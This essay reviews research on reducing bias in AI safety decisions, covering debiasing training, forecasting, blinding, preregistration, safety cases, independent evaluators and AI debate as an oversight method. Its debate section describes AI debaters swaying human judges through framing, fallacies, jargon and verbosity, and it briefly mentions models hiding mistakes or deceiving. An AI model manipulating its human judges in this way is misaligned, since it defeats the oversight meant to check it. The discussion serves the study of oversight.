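People who want less bias in decisions about AI can try to change how decision-makers think, or they can adopt procedures that limit how much decision-makers' wishes affect the result. Psychologists have run many trials of training and thinking techniques, while most of the evidence on procedures comes from medicine and environmental regulation. There seem to be no published trials of either approach inside an AI company.

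### Considering the opposite

The simplest technique is to ask people to imagine that the evidence had come out the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested it in *Considering the opposite* (1984) with two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about a disputed social issue and one on how they check their impression of someone's personality. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

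The question about the opposite result reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. This may be because people who already believe they are being fair see no reason to change when told to be fair, while the question gives them a specific way to check their judgment. For example, a safety researcher who has found a design flaw in a test that a model failed can ask whether she would have looked for one if the model had passed.

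But people may become less biased without reasoning any better. A review of this research, *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describes two ways this could happen. People who think of an opposing possibility may choose an answer halfway between it and their first view, or they may feel less certain and choose the middle of the scale. Either habit would help when the truth is moderate but mislead when it is extreme. For example, if a model has failed nine out of ten sound tests, a researcher who rates it halfway between "safe" and "dangerous" is much too optimistic.

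The effect can also be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high score that tended to pull their ratings up. Considering the opposite lowered their average rating of its costs from 6.21 to 5.75, about a third of a standard deviation, and the stated chance that they would use it again from 73.5 to 68.2 per cent. Both reductions were significant only by a lenient, one-sided test. It made no clear difference to their ratings of the supplier's service.

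### An hour of training

Training can reduce bias more than a single instruction can. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments for the research agency of the US intelligence services, each on three biases that affect intelligence analysts. Participants either watched a video of about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. The video explained the biases and suggested remedies, such as looking for other explanations. The game led players to make biased decisions, showed them how biased they had been, and gave them practice problems.

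| | Reduction in bias straight afterwards | Reduction at least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% or more | 24% or more |
| Video | 19% or more | 19% or more |

These are large effects for one session, and participants also improved on kinds of problems that the training had not covered. But they took the bias test in a study that had just taught them about bias, a reminder that researchers don't get at work.

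*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested the debiasing game without the reminder. Students at the French business school HEC Paris signed up to play the game, which they thought would improve their managerial decisions. They also solved a business case in an ordinary class, with a different teacher, and nobody had connected the case with the game. The study compared 182 students who solved the case after playing with 108 who solved it before.

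In the case, each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race in cold weather with an engine that sometimes failed. A graph of the temperatures at which the engine had failed looked inconclusive on its own. Another graph showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only a student who compared the two could see that the engine would almost certainly fail that day. NASA faced a similar decision before it launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

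*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports that 72.2 per cent of untrained students chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of trained students. The original abstract says that training made students 29 per cent less likely to race, but the journal's web page gives 19 per cent, which matches these figures.

Because the students chose their own training dates, better decision-makers might have signed up for earlier sessions. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked only at students who had played within three days of the case, before or after, and found a larger gap. Of those who played before the case, 48 per cent raced, compared with 73 per cent of those who played after it. That makes self-selection a less likely explanation. How long the benefit lasts is less clear. Of the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63 per cent raced, which is 9 points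 below the rate for untrained students. In a group so small, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The result is encouraging, but most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that this is also a single field experiment, which other researchers need to repeat elsewhere. None of these students had a bonus or a reputation that depended on the race. The game teaches people to look for evidence against what they believe, which should help with confirmation bias, but a researcher who wants a launch may know how to look for such evidence and still stop too soon.

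In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd suggests ways to address the motives behind biased reasoning. He proposes that people notice when an argument makes them uncomfortable, and that communities reward members for changing their minds. He also advises being nice to opponents, because irritation gives them another reason to reject an argument. Herd calls these ideas speculative and cites no trial of them among AI researchers.

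### Training forecasters

The best evidence that training improves real judgements comes from forecasting tournaments. In the Good Judgment Project, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to receive probability training or not, then had them forecast world events for months. The training taught habits such as starting from how often similar events had happened and combining several estimates. Trained forecasters were more accurate, and so were forecasters who worked in teams.

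Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) followed the training through four years of tournaments. It took less than an hour, and each year the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of the untrained. A forecaster who says 90 per cent about events that happen 75 per cent of the time would improve her score by about 11 per cent if she said 75 per cent instead, so the training helped roughly as much as correcting moderate overconfidence would. Friedman's two-minute warning to officials improved their scores by about 6 per cent, but they took the quiz immediately after the warning.

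Unlike the largest questions about AI, tournament questions had answers within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Most were also about events with many precedents, such as elections and treaties. A forecaster who has learned to start from the usual pace of change may do worse when the pace changes, and superforecasters did underestimate AI progress. The training seems more useful for questions such as whether a model will pass a given test by March.

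### Structured methods and separate estimates

Intelligence agencies have long recommended the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. An AI company could use it to work out why a model hid a mistake. Agencies taught the method for years without testing it rigorously, although it seems like a sensible remedy for confirmation bias.

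When David Mandel, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts, it did not improve accuracy. Analysts who had learned it were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method. Those trained in the method also skipped some steps, and the evidence on whether they showed less confirmation bias was mixed. The sample was small, so the method might still help a little.

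A statistical correction worked much better. Many analysts had given rival explanations probabilities that didn't add up to 100 per cent. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61 per cent. The simplest adjustment of this kind would change probabilities of 60, 40 and 20 per cent to 50, 33 and 17.

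A company could also average its safety staff's estimates, provided that they write them down before they talk to one another. Herd proposes something similar for public debate. People would state both their own view and an "all things considered" view that gives weight to other people's, so that listeners don't count the same opinion twice. But averaging would not remove a bias that the whole staff shared, such as wanting the launch to go ahead.

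### When having to explain makes people more biased

Having to justify themselves often makes members of the public reason better, but politicians may react differently. Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, compared 889 Danish councillors with 2,109 other Danes. They used the same kind of task as Baekgaard and colleagues, with a table showing the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users of two providers of care for the elderly. One provider had satisfied 83 per cent of its users and the other 75 per cent.

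Some participants were told, before they saw the table, that they would have to write an argument for their answer that they could use in a discussion with someone who disagreed. The results table gives the estimated share of correct answers among participants with the strongest views.

| | Answer they least wanted | Answer they most wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no explanation required | 57% | 92% |
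| Politicians, explanation required | 44% | 98% |
| Public, no explanation required | 32% | 83% |
| Public, explanation required | 47% | 81% |

Having to explain widened the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers from 35 to 54 points among politicians, but narrowed it from 51 to 34 points among the public. The change among politicians was significant, as was the difference between the two groups, but the change among the public was only marginally significant.

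Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the cause. In a separate experiment about schools, politicians who had to explain themselves spent 29 seconds reading the figures, compared with 24 seconds for those who didn't. If the same was true in the task about care, the politicians who had to explain themselves thought for longer but were less accurate.

Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians learn this on the job. Voters punish politicians for changing their minds, so a politician who has to give reasons may look for a defence of the position she already holds. The pattern in the data fits this: the effect appeared among councillors with at least five years in office but not among those first elected a year earlier. The experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these suited them, and more often turned to other considerations, such as equity, when they didn't.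 But the comparison between experienced and new councillors was exploratory, and those who win re-election may have been different from the start.

In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people judged better only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. These councillors did know, and it made their judgment worse. Unlike most members of the public, they had already defended a position publicly. Accountability probably helps people who have not yet committed themselves to a position, but it may harm those who have.

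A chief executive who has announced a launch date resembles the experienced councillor. If a committee asks her to explain why the model is safe, she may get better at arguing that it is safe without getting better at judging whether it is. A tester who has to explain her method to a reviewer before she has any results is better placed, because she has no conclusion to defend yet. Hearings are still useful for putting facts on the record, and people are more careful about claims that someone can check. In a 2015 study by Nyhan and Reifler, American state legislators who received letters about the risks of making false statements were less likely to get a bad rating from fact-checkers.

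### Hiding results and fixing rules in advance

Blind analysis hides the result from researchers so that they can't steer towards the answer they want. Physicists sometimes have a computer add a secret number to their measurements and subtract it only once they have agreed on how to analyse the data. A physicist who wants a particular result then can't tell which choices would produce it.

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) tested blinding directly by reviewing 21 medical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment the patients had received and others did not. The assessors who knew exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 per cent on average. Differences between treatments can't explain this, because both kinds of assessor worked on the same trials. AI companies could easily use blinding too. A person who reads transcripts for signs of deception doesn't need to know whether they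 come from the company's next product or from an old model, although she may recognise a model she has used for months.

Preregistration means recording the plan of a study before seeing the data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials of heart disease treatments funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, after researchers had to register what they would measure, only 2 did. Better standard care may have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

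Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 120 teams of researchers either to preregister an analysis or to develop it on altered data, a procedure called blinding. Both took about the same time, but the blinded teams departed from their plans less often, presumably because they had already run into the practical problems. This suggests that blinding would suit AI testing better than preregistration, since testers often can't foresee how a new model will behave.

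There is less evidence that fixing a threshold in advance works. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) had people choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. People tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had. This discrimination disappeared when they committed to criteria before learning about the candidates. A company may protect itself in the same way if it decides, before running its tests, which results would stop a launch, but this was a laboratory study of a different kind of choice.

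How well a threshold works also depends on what it applies to. The 7 per cent limit in the earlier example didn't prevent a bad release, because the bias was in the risk estimate that the researcher compared with it. A limit on something people can count, such as hidden mistakes in at most one trial in 500, leaves less room for interpretation. The company can still remove the limit when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic's dropped promise to pause illustrates. A threshold therefore protects better if someone outside the company has to agree to any change.

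### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants, and AI companies have begun to consider them. The format encourages motivated reasoning because the author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and collects support for it, much like the people with directional goals whom Kunda described. An author at an AI company also works for an employer that wants to sell the system.

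In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and missed serious hazards.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will have blind spots about their own systems. It proposes giving critics inside and outside the company the explicit job of finding flaws in the developer's argument that a system is safe. The developer would then have to resolve each doubt or change the system. This changes the critics' incentives, because they succeed by finding problems.

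They also ask how confident anyone should be in the final claim. They took a fragment of an argument that an AI system couldn't help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. If the parts are independent, 95 per cent confidence in the whole requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each, because

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

A small bias can therefore do a lot of damage. Suppose the evidence supports only 97 per cent confidence in each part. The confidence in the whole should then be

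0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81

A team that rates every part of its argument 2.3 points too high will report a 5 per cent chance that the argument fails, when the real figure is 19 per cent. No single rating would look unreasonable to a reviewer. Barrett and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim could make it more secure. This works less well if one team writes them all, since the same wishful thinking may have weakened each one.

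To make the ratings less subjective, they suggest a version of the Delphi method in which AI models take the place of human experts, giving estimates, seeing one another's reasoning and revising. Another team could then repeat the procedure to check the result, which is hard to do with human opinions. But a biased procedure can also give the same answer every time. Yang's AI agents reached different conclusions from identical data when he changed the labels, and models might similarly rate a system more leniently if it is described as a carefully tested product.

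Developers also have to decide when to stop looking for problems. Car and aircraft engineers have standards for how much checking each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough. A team can then reason correctly at every step and still reach the conclusion it wants by stopping when the argument looks good. A required minimum of checking would limit this. Nobody has tested the proposals as remedies for bias by comparing teams that used them with teams that didn't.

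### Outside evaluators

Outsiders have less reason to want a launch, unless their income depends on it. The best test of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

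Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. All the auditors had already been outsiders before the rules changed, so formal independence had achieved little. Many were probably lying rather than deceiving themselves, but the remedy should help in both cases. An auditor who earns the same whatever she finds has less reason to want the factory to pass, and repeated measurements reveal both honest and deliberate errors.

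Familiarity may also be a problem. Jodi Short and colleagues (2016) studied thousands of inspections of factory working conditions in 66 countries. Inspectors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, and when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the inspection. An evaluator who spends every day in an AI company's office will get to know the staff much better than these inspectors did.

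The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could still make a real difference. Someone inside the company can learn which tests it ran but left out of its report, as drug companies left out failed antidepressant trials, and can ask staff, while they still remember, why they dismissed a bad result. An outsider who receives only the finished report can't do either. The value of the promise therefore depends heavily on how much access evaluators get, and so far the companies have given them less than an employee has.

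Evaluators need independence as well as access. If a company can choose its evaluator and end the arrangement, the evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with it, as the auditors in Gujarat did. If the company can also decide what to redact, the public may not learn about the most important findings, as happened with METR's evidence on Anthropic's research. The Gujarat experiment suggests that companies should pay into a common fund, and that someone else should assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Regular rotation would limit how close evaluators get to a company, but it would also move them on just as they come to understand its systems.

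Evaluators may have biases of their own. Many entered the field because they worry about AI, and the forensic experts in Murrie's study shifted their scores towards the side they thought had hired them. Blind scoring would help here too, because an evaluator who doesn't know which company built a model can't favour or punish that company.

### Debate between AI systems

As AI systems take on harder work, people will find it difficult to judge their answers. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which one won. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for its flaws.

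The proposal has some experimental support. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read. People were right 88 per cent of the time with a debate between AI models to guide them, compared with 60 per cent without help.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debaters can win by exploiting the judge's biases. The researchers had AI models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tricks: repeating an early framing, committing logical fallacies, adding jargon or going on at length. The side given the trick was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Then 369 people each judged one debate, with a small bonus for the correct answer.

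The tricks moved judgements towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four seemed to help by similar amounts, but there were too few judges to confirm the effect of any one trick. Only 30 per cent of judges correctly identified which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent among the other judges.

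The paper's title overstates what the experiment shows. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and backfired with none, so the tricks tested were more effective than average. They also had no group that judged the stories without a debate. The 8.6-point shift shows that debate leaves people open to manipulation, but people who hear from only one AI system may be even more open to it.

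The judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. If the two cases were about equally common, overall accuracy was close to 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Speaking first may be a large advantage, or the first speakers may just have had the more plausible suspects, since there were only four stories and the same side always spoke first in each.

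Judges who said in their explanations that they had focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. The first group may simply have been better judges, so telling everyone to look at physical evidence might not help. Liu and colleagues propose testing checklists that make judges assess the evidence and the logic before they decide, as some researchers have recommended for courts. It would also be easy to have half the judges read the speeches in the opposite order.

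### What the remedies cost

Most of these remedies take time that people could spend on the research itself. An hour of training may bring only a small benefit, but it takes little time. Serious engagement with opponents takes much longer, and the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk spent 80 hours on it and barely changed their view. Herd acknowledges that working on one's biases always trades off against learning more about the subject. A company in a race risks a rival releasing its model during a month of outside review, so procedures that every company must follow are easier to accept than voluntary ones.

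People can also overcorrect for bias. Herd warns that his essay could leave some readers underconfident, particularly those who are already modest. For example, a researcher who has learned to distrust her first reaction might discount a clear warning sign.

A weak procedure may do harm by reassuring people. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and it is passed by an outside evaluator who never fails a safe model. If the evaluator catches 95 per cent of dangerous models, the risk falls to about 0.6 per cent. If she catches only 10 per cent, it falls only to about 9 per cent. A minister who can't tell these evaluators apart may approve the model with equal confidence in either case. Companies could reduce this problem by planting known faults in some models and publishing how many the evaluators find.

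Finally, people can use the language of debiasing against their opponents, as Yudkowsky warned. The training game does weaken people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others, at least on questionnaires. People can also abuse procedures this way. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz (2001) found from the tobacco industry's internal documents that Philip Morris had promoted strict-sounding standards for epidemiology in the 1990s. Some versions would have discounted any finding of an increase in risk smaller than a doubling, and therefore most of the evidence on second-hand smoke.

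An AI company could likewise insist that outsiders preregister and replicate every study that finds its model dangerous, while accepting its own reassuring tests without either. Critics of the company could demand both only for studies that find the model safe. The requirements are harder to misuse if both sides agree on them before anyone runs the tests.
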